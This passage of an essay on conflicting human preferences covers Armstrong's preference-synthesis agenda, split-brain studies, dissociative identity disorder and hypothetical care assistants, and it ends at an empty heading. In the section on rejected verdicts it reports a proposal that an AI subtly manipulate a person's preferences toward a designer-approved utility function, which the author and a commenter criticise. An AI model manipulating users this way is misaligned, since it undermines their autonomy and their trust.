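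Armstrong argues that even a poor approximation of his theory would be much safer than no theory. Without one, an AI might abolish close relationships because they sometimes cause pain. Anyone can see that most people's preferences rule this out, so a very intelligent AI should see it too. A commenter assumed that the procedure was separate from the AI, which would receive only the finished utility function, and objected that the AI's intelligence is then no reason to expect the procedure to work well. Armstrong's argument does depend on the procedure being a good definition of what people want. If it is, an intelligent AI has a good chance of avoiding obvious violations of that definition.

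The protections also depend on the person having protective preferences, which a patient with anorexia who values thinness above survival may lack. An accurate synthesis of her preferences might endorse the illness, and only the designers' final check could prevent that. Armstrong allows for such a check and warns designers to recognise when they are overriding someone with their own judgement.

### Whether the details matter

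Throughout the procedure, someone has to choose defaults, such as how to scale the scores and which preferences count as identity preferences. Armstrong hopes these choices won't make the result bad, even though they change it. His example is a person who gives roughly equal weight to two moral theories, one about total well-being and the other about average well-being. A powerful AI might create very different worlds depending on whether the split was 50/50 or 45/55. But someone who feels the theories matter about equally has no reason to consider one of those worlds fine and the other disastrous.

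Ana's case fits this fairly well. If we scale her preferences so that the worst evening scores 0 and the best scores 1, and keep the weight of an entertaining evening at 2.5, videos at nine still score highest, at about 3.1. The late night now scores 2.5 and the early night 2, so the assistant would now lift the block at 11.30. Ana can live with either outcome, but the choice of scale would matter far more to a person with scrupulosity, because it might determine whether she spends the night repeating a prayer.

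The defaults can also assign values that make no sense. Armstrong's egg-sorting robot has no preference between a blue egg on the conveyor belt and one elsewhere, so the procedure sets the average value of both groups to zero. As a result, it gives some positions on the belt a positive value. Another of the robot's meta-preferences, that only the bins should matter, then removes these values. But Armstrong wrote the robot's meta-preferences himself, and a real person might not have one that corrects the error.

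*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* questions this reliance on meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. It also compares the agenda to early image-recognition software, which had many hand-designed parts and performed worse than large models with few such parts. Armstrong replies that researchers could tell whether image recognition worked by checking the answers. Nobody has the correct utility function for Ana to check against, so more data can't reveal that the designers oversimplified her.

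Another commenter argued that generalising may require solving philosophy first. He valued the existence of positive conscious experiences, but had no idea how to extend this to every physical system, because he couldn't tell which systems were conscious. Armstrong replied that this was a symbol grounding problem, and agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it. His reply moves the difficulty to another step without reducing it. The problem hardly affects Ana's bedtime, but she could soon face a mild version of it. If she values evenings with her friend, the assistant may have to decide whether an evening with a convincing virtual copy of the friend counts.

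### When the person rejects the verdict

Some preferences refer to themselves, such as a preference that all simple meta-preferences should count for less, which is itself a simple meta-preference. Armstrong's ordering excludes these, and he thinks the purely logical puzzles among them are probably solvable. He worries more about a common human reaction. If an AI told someone "this is what you really prefer", he expects she would reject any answer because a machine had worked it out for her. He compares this to a Gödel sentence, a mathematical statement that refers to its own unprovability, because the best procedure by her standards would be one that nobody had used on her.

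If the AI told Ana at 11.30 that she really wants an early night, she might well object to being told and open the app to make the point, even if she had been about to go to bed. Her objection wouldn't be a mistake for the AI to correct, because she cares about who decides, and the procedure can't give that its full weight while also producing a verdict on what she wants.

Armstrong suggested that the AI propose a first version of the utility function and refine it as the person responds. He added that designers who were confident that the function was safe might want the AI to subtly manipulate her preferences towards it. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't simply let people change the function, and warned that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less.

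The commenter is right. The designers would also have to judge the function safe without her agreement, and once the AI had steered her, her agreement would no longer be evidence that it was safe. Involving her is much better, but it brings back an old difficulty, because she would revise the function in one direction at six and in the other at 11.30.

Armstrong also admitted that a fixed utility function seems to prevent people from continuing to learn and improve morally, which many want to do. He could account for some of this moral learning, since people whose values stay the same can still learn facts that change what they support. But he had no definition of improvement that distinguished it from random drift, and he thought his account missed some of what he meant by moral growth.

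### From synthesis to concept extrapolation

Armstrong called his plan version 0.9 because he expected to revise it. The original plan had left rationality among the meta-preferences. In *Toy model #6* he gave it an explicit role and defined it through one-step hypotheticals about contradictions between lower-level preferences. For Ana, this might mean asking her whether she should give up the early night or the episode, though her answer would still depend on when the assistant asked.

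Armstrong then turned to extending preferences to new situations. He saw human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and considered their being underdefined the hardest of these faults. In a set of slides in *“Generalised” models*, he gave the example of a Croatian communist in the 1980s who was also a Yugoslav nationalist. Such a person could have strong political preferences that gave no clear guidance once Yugoslavia broke up.

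By 2022, when he gave the podcast interview AXRP published as *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong was at a company called Aligned AI, working on what he now called concept extrapolation. Suppose an AI learns to recognise happiness from pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" printed on it and every other face has "sad". Either the face or the word could explain the labels. When the AI later sees a frowning face marked "happy", it should notice that the two no longer match and list the possible replacements for its concept of happiness. Armstrong's group published a test of this ability for image-recognition software. He also had a mathematical framework, but it was so general that extrapolation could succeed in some cases and fail in others, and he thought experiments would be more informative.

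Armstrong presented this as a continuation of the 2019 plan, and he still included meta-preferences and denied that human values have a true essence. Ana's request at six has always gone together with both a night's sleep and her mother's rule, and a holiday might separate them. Armstrong thought that most of the difficulty was getting the right candidate onto the list. In Ana's case, her brother and her friend have already supplied the list, and the hard part is choosing from it.

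Armstrong regarded asking the person as a stopgap for present systems. One of his tentative suggestions for the longer term was to add the logarithms of the values that each candidate gives to an outcome. This ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying the values, as Nash's bargain does. He conceded that it works badly when the candidates are direct opposites, as they are at 11.30. Her brother's account gives 1 to keeping the block and 0 to lifting it, and her friend's gives the reverse, so both products are zero. If the assistant raises the matter before nine, when the hour of videos is still possible, both accounts can give that evening some value, so the method can choose it.

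## Split-brain patients: one person or two

Ana's brother and her friend can only guess at the parts inside her, but in a small number of people, surgeons have created a division that shows up on a brain scan. They cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. These "split-brain" patients are the most likely people to have two sets of wants in one body, if anyone does.

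### The operation and the classic tests

Split-brain surgery at first seemed to change very little. According to The Scientist's *Split Brain Syndrome*, patients in the 1940s did about as well on tests of vision, handedness and language after surgery as before it. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry found that cats and monkeys also seemed ordinary afterwards. *A little history goes a long way* describes how he also cut the crossing of their optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals only to the hemisphere on its own side. He trained an animal with one eye covered, then tested it with the other eye covered instead. It generally had to relearn the task from the beginning.

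Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga adapted the idea for people in the 1960s. Human patients needed no further surgery, because whatever lies to the left of the point a person is looking at goes to the right hemisphere, and vice versa. A researcher asks the patient to stare at a dot and flashes a picture to one side of it, too briefly for the eyes to move. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech.

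Patients could easily name pictures shown on their right. When a picture appeared on their left, they typically said they had seen nothing, but they could pick out the matching object with their left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers from both sides of the current dispute, describes a patient called Joe. After the word "Texas" appeared on his left, he drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and did not know why. In another test the same patient, whom research papers call J.W., saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog.

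These tests measure perception, and few patients have enough language in the right hemisphere for a researcher to ask it about wants. One exception was P.S., a teenager who could spell answers with his left hand. In *A Divided Mind* (1977), Joseph LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Gazzaniga reported that he said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman. When the key word of the question appeared only in his left visual field, he spelled "automobile race" with his left hand. This is some of the most direct evidence that the hemispheres can have different wants, but it is a single answer, and many teenagers would name two careers if asked twice.

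### The shovel and the chicken shed

P.S. also took part in the most famous split-brain trial, which Gazzaniga and LeDoux described in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). He saw a chicken claw on his right and a snowy scene on his left, and then had to choose the pictures that went with them. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but his left hemisphere, which had to explain both choices, had seen only the claw. Asked why he chose them, P.S. said without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

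Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that produces a plausible explanation for whatever the person does and feels. Half of P.S.'s answer was true, since he did choose the chicken because of the claw, but a listener could not have told from the way he spoke which half to believe.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe something similar in a patient they call TJ. She could not copy simple patterns in coloured blocks with her right hand, and after struggling she said there was something wrong with her eyes. She then copied five of six patterns with her left hand. The researchers present this as an anecdote because she attempted only two patterns with her right hand before they stopped the test.

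These examples don't establish the theory, since a patient can guess wrongly without having a special system for guessing. Peter Carruthers's view that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others would also explain what P.S. said about the shovel. On either account, P.S. made a reasonable guess from poor evidence, and his mistake was not recognising it as a guess.

### A challenge to the textbooks

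Pinto, Neville and colleagues questioned the textbook account in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). Jarrett explains in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks* (2017) that they tested two patients in five experiments over several years. A shape or picture appeared on one side of a screen, and the patient reported what or where it was, aloud or by pointing with the left or right hand. In other trials, the patient compared shapes on the two sides.

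Neither patient could make the comparisons, which agrees with the older work. But they could report what was on either side by speech or with either hand, well above chance, and this held even when they were highly confident of their answers. One patient did better with pictures on the left when matching them to other pictures, and with pictures on the right when matching them to words, regardless of how he responded. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious agent, who receives two streams of information and cannot combine them.

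Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, proposed three other explanations. The hemispheres might signal to each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face (cross-cueing). Each hemisphere might have enough control over the arm on its own side to point with it. Or crude information, such as where a shape is, might cross through deeper structures that the surgeon leaves intact.

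There is good evidence that patients use cues. In 1971 Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard flashed one of two digits in the left visual field of two patients, who could name it but took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than for digits on the right. One of them could name any number from 2 to 9, taking longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until a number "stood out". Volz and colleagues complain that Pinto's group reported no reaction times for the experiments with spoken answers, where a delay would have revealed cueing. They also say that only the location of a shape crossed between the hemispheres, while Pinto and colleagues claim that its identity did too.

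Volz's group thinks the right hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. Its evidence includes a 1994 experiment in which split-brain patients searched a display for a target. They found it about twice as fast when half the display was on each side, as though two people were sharing the search. People with intact brains were no faster with the divided display.

The dispute is partly about what counts as unity. Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, distinguish being one agent from having one unified experience, and argue that it is uncertain whether Pinto's patient D.D.C. is unified in either sense. His experience is especially hard to see as fully unified if he can't compare two shapes in front of him. A later study of D.D.C., *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), found that he was very confident about such comparisons but very bad at them.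 He could combine the two sides when the task made him work slowly and in steps.

De Haan and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not yet show whether these patients have one consciousness or two, and suggested a test that doesn't rely on hand movements or speech. The patient would choose freely among four options by imagining something different for each, and a researcher would use a brain scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere. If the two hemispheres regularly chose differently, it would be hard to argue that one mind was choosing. The test would also tell us more about what patients want than trials in which they name shapes.

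### A centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues compared three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum with a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. According to UC Santa Barbara, BT's surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped when an artery became congested. In one test, the patients counted fingers that a researcher held up on their left. In another, a researcher touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to show where the touch was, either on the same hand or at the matching place on the other.

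| Patient | Fibres left | Months since surgery | Fingers counted on the left | Touches located on the same hand | Touches located on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm | 70 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | None | 6 | 2 of 5 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | None | 34 | 0 of 3 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | None | 26 | Not tested | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

Bekir and colleagues had expected BT to pass only the visual tests, because anatomists associate the fibres he kept with vision, but he passed the others too. Brain scans by the same group fit this result. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients who had kept some fibres, even when only a centimetre was left, and that a complete cut severely disrupted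 this coordination.

Bekir and colleagues think their results support the classical picture over Pinto's. But they tested the three fully divided patients within three years of surgery, while Pinto's group tested patients many years after theirs. Both could be right if patients gradually learn to coordinate their hemispheres. BT had also had the longest time to recover, and some earlier patients with a similar remnant failed certain tests a few months after surgery. With four patients and sometimes only three trials, the study is too small to separate the effect of the fibres from the effect of time. The results do suggest that integration doesn't fall steadily as a surgeon cuts more fibres, and that a small remnant may preserve nearly all of it.

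### Counting minds and persons

Suppose scientists worked out exactly which information crosses between the hemispheres. Philosophers would still disagree about how many minds a patient has.

Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, rejected each of the obvious answers about how many minds split-brain patients have. The right hemisphere acts too intelligently to be a mindless machine. The patients are too well coordinated outside the laboratory to have two minds, and too disconnected inside it to have one. Nor does it seem that a second mind could exist only during an experiment. Nagel concluded that the patients have no whole number of minds, because our idea of a single mind assumes the integration that most brains have and breaks down when a brain has only some of it. Speaks (2006), in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, points out that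 if we explain what a person is in terms of minds, the number of persons is also in doubt.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described the patients as having two streams of consciousness. For Parfit, experiences belong to one stream because the person is aware of them together, which doesn't require a self who owns them all. He imagined someone who can divide his mind at will and who, short of time in a physics exam, works on a problem by two methods at once, one with each hand. Ten minutes later he reunites his mind and remembers doing both calculations. *Split Brains*, a paper comparing Parfit with Thomas Nagel, says that both deny the patients have any countable number of minds. Nagel found this disturbing, but Parfit thought that once we know what each stream contains and how the streams are related, we have nothing left to find out.

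Schechter (2018) argues in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person. Part of her evidence for two minds is that some patients tried to get round the tests. Godfrey-Smith's review of the book, which has the same title, describes patients who used a finger of the left hand to write on the back of the right, apparently to pass on what the right hemisphere had seen. Some experimenters had to tell them not to write. The writing could have been a compulsive movement, but compulsion would not explain why they chose the one surface where the message would get through.

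The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* argues that a split-brain patient is one person because the patient's two thinkers can't tell themselves apart. Persons can think of themselves as the object of someone else's thoughts, which is how they can be shy or embarrassed. People ordinarily pick themselves out by the body they feel from the inside and move at will, but the two thinkers feel and move the same body, so neither can pick itself out from the other. After the left hand does something odd, the patient may say "I didn't mean to do that", but never blames somebody else. Because the two thinkers can't regard each other as others, they can't live as two persons, and together they make up one.

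Many people reply that they would surely notice a second thinker in their own body. Schechter answers that someone who quits a drug and relapses several times in one day asks what is wrong with her, rather than concluding that she shares her body with someone else. Split-brain patients have also had years of seizures they couldn't control, so an action they didn't intend may not seem very strange to them.

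Schechter allows that if the speaking side started to call the other side "she", we would be more inclined to count two people. One objection is that this makes the number of persons depend on what patients learn to say. But her claim is about a basic capacity, and a patient who had read her book would have only a theory that there was a second thinker. I think this answers the objection, but it leaves open why two thinkers who fail to recognise each other couldn't be two persons making a mistake.

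### When the hands disagree

De Haan and colleagues suggest that soon after the operation a patient may have an "alien hand", which moves without the conscious control of the person who speaks. Suppose Leo, a few weeks after his operation, asks his care robot for his blue shirt. His left hand grabs the red one and won't let go. Leo says he wants the blue one and didn't mean to grab the red one.

| Answer | What the left hand's grip is | What it implies for a helper |
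|---|---|---|
| The right hemisphere has no mind | An unwanted movement | Free the hand and bring the blue shirt |
| Pinto and colleagues: one agent with divided perception | A slip, or a choice that Leo has trouble reporting | Let Leo look at both shirts, then ask him again |
| Nagel: no whole number of minds | Neither clearly a second mind's choice nor a mere movement | Counting minds won't settle it, so compare the costs of being wrong |
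| Parfit: two streams | Possibly a desire in the stream that can't speak | Comfort and distress matter in either stream |
| Schechter: two minds, one person | Possibly the intention of one of two thinkers | Treat Leo as one person, but don't take his words as all that he wants |

The last column is inferred from the philosophers' views on minds and persons, since they did not write about care robots. Every answer except the first gives the robot a reason to find out whether the hand is pursuing anything. The robot could swap the shirts around and watch which one the hand takes. If the hand grabs whatever is nearest, it is probably just grasping. If it finds the red shirt wherever the robot puts it, something in Leo prefers red. An assistant that only takes spoken or typed requests would miss this evidence, and if it asked Leo again, the answer would mostly come from the same hemisphere as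 before.

Schechter's view has the most complicated consequences. Because Leo is one person, he has one bank account and gives one consent, and the robot shouldn't mediate as if he were two residents. But two thinkers make him up and only one of them speaks, so what that thinker says doesn't automatically represent Leo. Speech does have a practical advantage, because the speaking side can hear an explanation, make an agreement and be asked about it later.

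That is enough for choosing a shirt. The robot can bring the blue one without forcing the hand open, and perhaps offer the red one tomorrow. If Leo agreed aloud to an operation but his left hand kept pushing the consent form away, the doctors should wait, ask again on another day, and provide a simple way to answer yes or no with that hand.

Sometimes a patient's words don't conflict with what her hand does, because the speaking side of her brain lacks the information the hand is acting on. TJ insisted she felt nothing when researchers put an object in her left hand, although she could locate touches on that hand perfectly. If she said nothing was wrong while her left hand tugged at a tight strap on her wrist, a helper should loosen the strap, whether she is one person or two.

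### What carries over to people with intact brains

Split-brain patients show that someone can say "I", behave normally in company and explain an action fluently even when the processes behind the explanation had no access to the action's cause. The experiments with swapped photographs give evidence of this in ordinary people, and they are a better guide to how often it happens, because split-brain patients are few and had severe epilepsy before surgery.

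It is much less clear that the patients reveal two minds in everyone. De Haan and colleagues note that if both hemispheres are conscious after the operation, it seems both must have been conscious before it, and they count this as a reason to doubt the two-mind view. Someone could instead accept that everyone has two minds, or hold that the fibres normally join what would otherwise be two minds into one. BT's results fit the last idea but don't rule out the others.

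Ana's conflict is also different in kind. Nothing suggests that her wish to sleep is in one hemisphere and her wish for videos in the other, and her corpus callosum is intact. At 11.30 she remembers what she asked for at six, and she may feel both wants at once. Schechter thinks neither thinker in a split-brain patient can look inward and find the other's wants, so each would learn of a conflict only by noticing actions it hadn't intended. She mentions a 2001 report of patients with partial damage to the corpus callosum who did seem aware of conflicting intentions. To feel torn, a person needs access to both sides of the conflict, so Ana's struggle over the phone is evidence that she isn't divided in the way Leo is.

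## Dissociative identity disorder: who decides for the person

Psychiatrists diagnose dissociative identity disorder (DID) in people who seem to have two or more distinct identities that control their behaviour at different times, and who have gaps in memory too large to be ordinary forgetting. Unlike Leo's two hemispheres, which are both active as he reaches for a shirt, the identities in DID mostly take turns, and one may say that she knows nothing of what another did yesterday. An assistant could therefore receive an instruction from someone who later denies having given it.

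### The diagnosis and its disputed causes

The American Psychiatric Association added dissociative identity disorder to its manual in 1980 under the name multiple personality disorder. Sar, in *What every clinician should know about dissociative identity disorder*, put its prevalence at 1.1–1.5% of the general population, 5.4% of psychiatric inpatients and 14% of psychiatric emergency patients. But the World Health Organization's older manual, ICD-10, described it as rare and noted a controversy over whether therapists or cultures produce it. *Revisiting False-Positive and Imitated Dissociative Identity Disorder* (2021) reports estimates from 0.4% to 14% in clinical settings, with lower figures in European studies and in studies that used diagnostic interviews with inpatients. The high figures may therefore depend partly on how researchers look for the disorder.

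*Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* (2025) describes three accounts of its cause. On the trauma account, a child who suffers severe abuse or neglect, often by someone she depends on, copes by keeping the experience apart from the rest of her life, and her personality never becomes unified. On the schema mode account, the identities are extreme versions of the shifts in mood and coping that everyone has. On the sociocognitive account, suggestible people learn a role from therapists and the media. The psychologist Nicholas Spanos reduced the role to a few rules, which *Fact or Factitious?* (2012) quotes. Under these rules, the patient behaves as though several people share her body, treats the one the therapist has been talking to as unaware of the rest, and acts as another when the therapist signals.

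*Dissociation, trauma, and borderline personality disorder* (2022) supports the trauma account by reporting a meta-analysis that found strong associations between dissociation and abuse by caregivers. But the meta-analysis concerns dissociation in general, which includes feelings of unreality and numbness, and it doesn't show that abuse creates identities. Researchers on this side also argue, as in *Dissociative Part-Dependent Resting-State Activity in Dissociative Identity Disorder* (2014), that actors who imitated the identities could not reproduce patients' patterns of brain activity and bodily response. This is evidence against the idea that patients are simply pretending, but it is weaker evidence against Spanos's view, because someone who has sincerely lived a role for ten years may well differ from an actor who has practised it for a week.

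Brain studies haven't settled the matter. *Overt and covert processing of self-relevance information in dissociative identity disorder* (2025) compared how patients, simulators and controls reacted to words, some of which were processed without awareness. Reactions were slower to consciously processed words. In patients this was clearest in the identity that avoids traumatic memories, while in simulators it appeared in both identities. *A neurostructural biomarker of dissociative amnesia* (Dimitrova, Dean and colleagues, 2023) proposed a marker in the hippocampus, a region essential for memory. But *Biomarkers of dissociation* (2023), an editorial, described a study that failed to find the brain regions its researchers had predicted, and called for tests in independent samples.

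### Whether one identity knows what another knows

For an assistant, whether the identities share memories matters more than what caused the disorder. If one identity truly can't access another's memories, the assistant may be the only link between them.

Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, tested amnesia between identities with a method for detecting concealed knowledge. Patients chose two identities, one that remembered a traumatic past and one that reported no memory of it. Each gave details such as a favourite food or a best friend's name. Two weeks later the amnesic identity learned three unrelated words and had to press "yes" for those and "no" for all others, within 800 milliseconds. The other words included her own details and the other identity's. People are slower to press "no" for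 a word that means something to them.

| Mean reaction time (milliseconds) | Irrelevant words | Other identity's details | Own details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (9) | 462 | 487 | 491 |
| Simulators (23) | 471 | 497 | 525 |
| Controls (27) | 449 | 452 | 480 |

Controls had no other identity, so their middle column contains additional irrelevant words. The patients had rated the other identity's details as hardly more relevant to them than random words, but they slowed down for those details about as much as for their own. The simulators, amateur actors told to hide their recognition, couldn't hide it either.

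Nine patients is a small group, and their slowing for their own details was not statistically significant, so even the benchmark was weak. A word might also slow someone down without her being able to say why. Huntjens and colleagues reply that she would then have rated it as somewhat relevant. The patients did rate the other identity's details slightly higher than irrelevant words, at 3.7 against 2.6 on a nine-point scale, and a statistical test on nine people could easily miss a real difference of that size.

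Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*. Twelve patients listened to one short story in one identity and a second story in another. About 45 minutes later, in the first identity, they could recall only 8% of the second story unprompted. But when shown sentences on a screen, they recognised 35% of those from the second story and wrongly accepted only 1% of invented ones. Actors imitating DID recognised 1% of the second story's sentences, people who had never heard it recognised 2%, and people who had heard both stories as themselves recognised 88%.

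The patients therefore knew more than they could report, but less than an undivided listener would. Their memory was also worse in general. They recalled only 20% of the story they had heard in the same identity, while the actors recalled 39%. That agrees with *Dissociative identity state-dependent working memory in dissociative identity disorder* (2022), which describes poorer memory and slower reactions as the most replicated difference between patients and simulators. Both memory experiments needed patients who could switch identities on request, and Marsh and colleagues had to drop three people who couldn't, so the samples may be missing more sharply divided patients.

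Huntjens and colleagues conclude that the diagnosis should describe the amnesia as something the patient experiences. That experience still matters to an assistant, because someone who can't recall an appointment will miss it, even if she would recognise it on a list.

### Persons, agents or states

Elyn Saks, a legal scholar, argued in *Jekyll on Trial* (1997) that some identities may be persons in their own right. On her account, they meet Daniel Dennett's six conditions for being a person, including rationality, language and self-consciousness, and have their own characters, histories and sense of self.

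Her collaborator on that book, Stephen Behnke, later argued against this in *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke, 2001), using the example of an ordinary man called Norm. Norm on Mondays is rational, self-conscious and able to talk, so he meets all of Dennett's conditions, but he isn't a different person from Norm on Tuesdays. The conditions distinguish people from plants, but they can't show that Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens are two people, since one man meets them under both names.

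Their own test relies on two facts that they think are together enough to make the identities one person. The identities share a whole body, including one brain, and their chains of memory meet somewhere, perhaps in a childhood before the disorder began. They admit that the second is hard to prove from patients' reports, but the memory experiments help because they detect shared knowledge that a patient doesn't report.

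An opponent can argue that the identities aren't one person because they don't share a continuous personality, but a heroin addict who undergoes a religious conversion still inherits what his grandfather left him. The opponent can also require that each identity be aware of what the other does and able to control it, but nobody can control what he did yesterday, and he may not remember it either. This last reply works best when the identities take turns. It is weaker when both are conscious at the same time, because one may then be watching something happen that she can't stop, and she is never in that position with her own past.

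Two philosophers take intermediate positions. Stephen Braude, in *First Person Plural* (1991), held that the identities are separate centres of self-awareness, each experiencing certain thoughts and actions as its own. But he thought their shared skills and well-organised division of labour point to a single underlying subject. Jennifer Radden, in *Divided Minds and Successive Selves* (1996), was more willing to speak of several selves, each with its own aims, traits and persistence over time, and asked how far a later self should be held responsible for what an earlier one did.

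If Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke are right that someone with dissociative identity disorder is one person, there is one patient, one bank account and one body to protect. But Norm on Monday has no general authority over Norm on Tuesday, so an assistant can't work out which identity's wish to follow just from knowing that both are the same person.

### What courts have decided

American courts have had to choose among identities when someone with DID commits a crime. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke find three tests in their rulings:

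- In *State v. Grimsley* (1982), Robin Grimsley said that an identity called Jennifer had been driving drunk. The court held her responsible because whoever was in control was conscious and acting voluntarily.
- In *United States v. Denny-Shaffer* (1993), a woman had taken a newborn from a hospital. The appeal court ruled that the trial court should also have considered whether her dominant, or "host", identity knew what was happening.
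- In *State v. Rodrigues* (1984), the court said that each identity must be examined, but it did not say what to do if some were guilty and others innocent.

Saks would answer the question that *Rodrigues* left open by excusing any defendant with DID unless every identity either took part in the crime or could have prevented it and didn't. She thinks this follows even if the identities are only fragments of one person, because an act that much of a person had no part in may not represent her, and because courts have excused sleepwalkers. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke reply that if the identities aren't persons, the court should ask, as it would of any defendant, whether she understood and could control what she was doing at the time.

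MDedge's *Dissociative identity disorder* reports that the insanity defence rarely succeeds when it is based on the disorder. Matthews (2003), in *Establishing Personal Identity in Cases of DID*, describes a mixed record and takes the central question to be whether the accused is the individual who committed the offence. A court has to answer yes or no about a past act, whereas an AI assistant deals with acts that haven't happened yet and can wait, ask, or do part of what someone wants.

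### An appointment and a secret

Nora has DID. An identity called June goes to work and manages the calendar. Another, Kit, appears when something frightens Nora. Kit says he can listen while June is in control, but June reports no memory of the time when Kit is. June has found a lump in her neck and booked a biopsy for Thursday. Kit is terrified of hospitals. On Tuesday night the assistant receives a message signed by Kit that says, "Cancel it, and don't tell June."

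| Rule | What the assistant does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Serve whoever is present (*Grimsley*) | Cancels and says nothing | June can rebook on Wednesday and Kit can cancel again that night |
| Serve the usual identity (*Denny-Shaffer*) | Keeps the booking | She may know least about the rest of Nora's life |
| Serve the identity with most access to shared memory | Cancels | Kit knows more than June, but he is deciding out of fear |
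| Require agreement (*Rodrigues*, Saks) | Keeps the booking, or never makes it | June didn't ask Kit before she booked |
| Follow advance instructions | Depends on what they say | One identity may have written them alone |

The court cases only suggest the rules, since no court was ruling on an assistant. None of the rules is safe for every request, but the assistant doesn't need one here. Keeping the booking forces nobody into anything, because the doctor has to ask for consent and whoever is present on Thursday can still refuse the needle. If the assistant cancels, June loses the choice without knowing it. So it should keep the appointment, tell Kit that it is doing so, and offer to ask the clinic for a quiet room or a first visit without needles. This reasoning weakens if the procedure involves sedation, since June could consent and Kit could wake up halfway through.

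Suppose Kit also keeps a diary on the phone about what happened to him as a child. The assistant has a strong reason to keep it private, because June may have no memory of those events and could be badly shaken to hear about them from a machine. But if June asks what she did on Tuesday night, the assistant shouldn't make up an answer. It can say there is a private entry it has agreed not to open, and it should warn Kit beforehand that it will say this. It shouldn't promise to hide a cancelled biopsy, because June needs to know about it to look after the body they share.

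The assistant also can't verify who is typing. The researcher who tested Marsh and colleagues' participants didn't know which were actors, and rated the actors' amnesia, voices and posture much like the patients'. A controlling partner who picks up Nora's phone could sign as Kit, which is a good reason never to cancel medical care silently on the basis of a signature alone.

If Spanos is even partly right, the assistant could deepen the division by creating a profile for every identity and asking who else is there. It can use the names Nora gives it and leave it to her to introduce anyone new.

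### Why Ana's solution is harder for Nora

Ana can choose on a quiet Saturday what the assistant should do at 11.30, and at 11.30 she will remember choosing it, just as Ulysses, tied to the mast, knew that he had given the order himself. On Nora's Saturday, either June or Kit answers, and the other may regard the answer as somebody else's order.

Advance instructions for Nora therefore need the agreement of each identity who regularly takes control, given while that identity is present. The assistant can help by carrying a draft between them over several weeks. This gives it a power over Nora that it doesn't have over Ana, because it will hold a fuller record of Nora's life than June can recall, and June may never learn what it leaves out of a summary. It should pass on drafts word for word and let each identity see what the assistant has shared in that identity's name.

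Some people who live as several selves, and call themselves "plural" or "multiple", would object to much of this. Many don't want to be treated as ill. The current American diagnostic manual partly supports their view, because it requires distress or impaired functioning for the diagnosis. Gergő Ribáry and colleagues interviewed six such people in 2017 and found that they differed widely in how much their selves remembered and how well they controlled switching, though most managed everyday life fairly well. Six people found through internet forums can't represent everyone who lives this way, but the interviews show that an assistant shouldn't assume that several names on one account mean a crisis.

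A plural user would have particular reason to resent the *Denny-Shaffer* rule, which treats one self as the real customer and the others as her symptoms. Many plural groups have their own house rules, and an assistant can follow those without deciding whether the members are persons. Suppose a group says that any member may change dinner plans but that two must agree to cancel a doctor's appointment. The assistant can't confirm that two have agreed, but it can require two messages sent on different days, which would also slow down a partner who used the phone to pose as them.

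## Whether an AI should help a divided person integrate

Ana's assistant could also help her become less divided, instead of taking her conflict as given and looking for the best way to act on it. People already pay therapists for this kind of help. In Internal Family Systems (IFS) therapy, clients talk to their parts. *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet's New Favorite Therapy* (McAllen, 2025) mentions an app that lets users "talk to AI like a real IFS practitioner".

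### What integration could mean

A conflict between parts can end in several ways, or not end at all:

| Outcome | What happens to the parts | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Two parts become one, with a single set of wants | She wants a pleasant, restful evening and no longer feels two pulls |
| Cooperation | Both keep their wants and settle on an arrangement | Videos at nine, block from eleven |
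| Changing one part to suit another | One part gives up or revises a want | She stops caring about the videos, or about her mother's rule |
| Leaving the conflict alone | Both keep their wants, with no arrangement | She goes on setting the block and lifting it |

Ana's two opposite requests would stop whether her parts merged or only one of them changed, so the assistant could hardly tell from its records which had happened. The difference matters to Ana because merging would reconcile her two wants, while a change in only one part would mean she had lost one of them.

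### The case for helping

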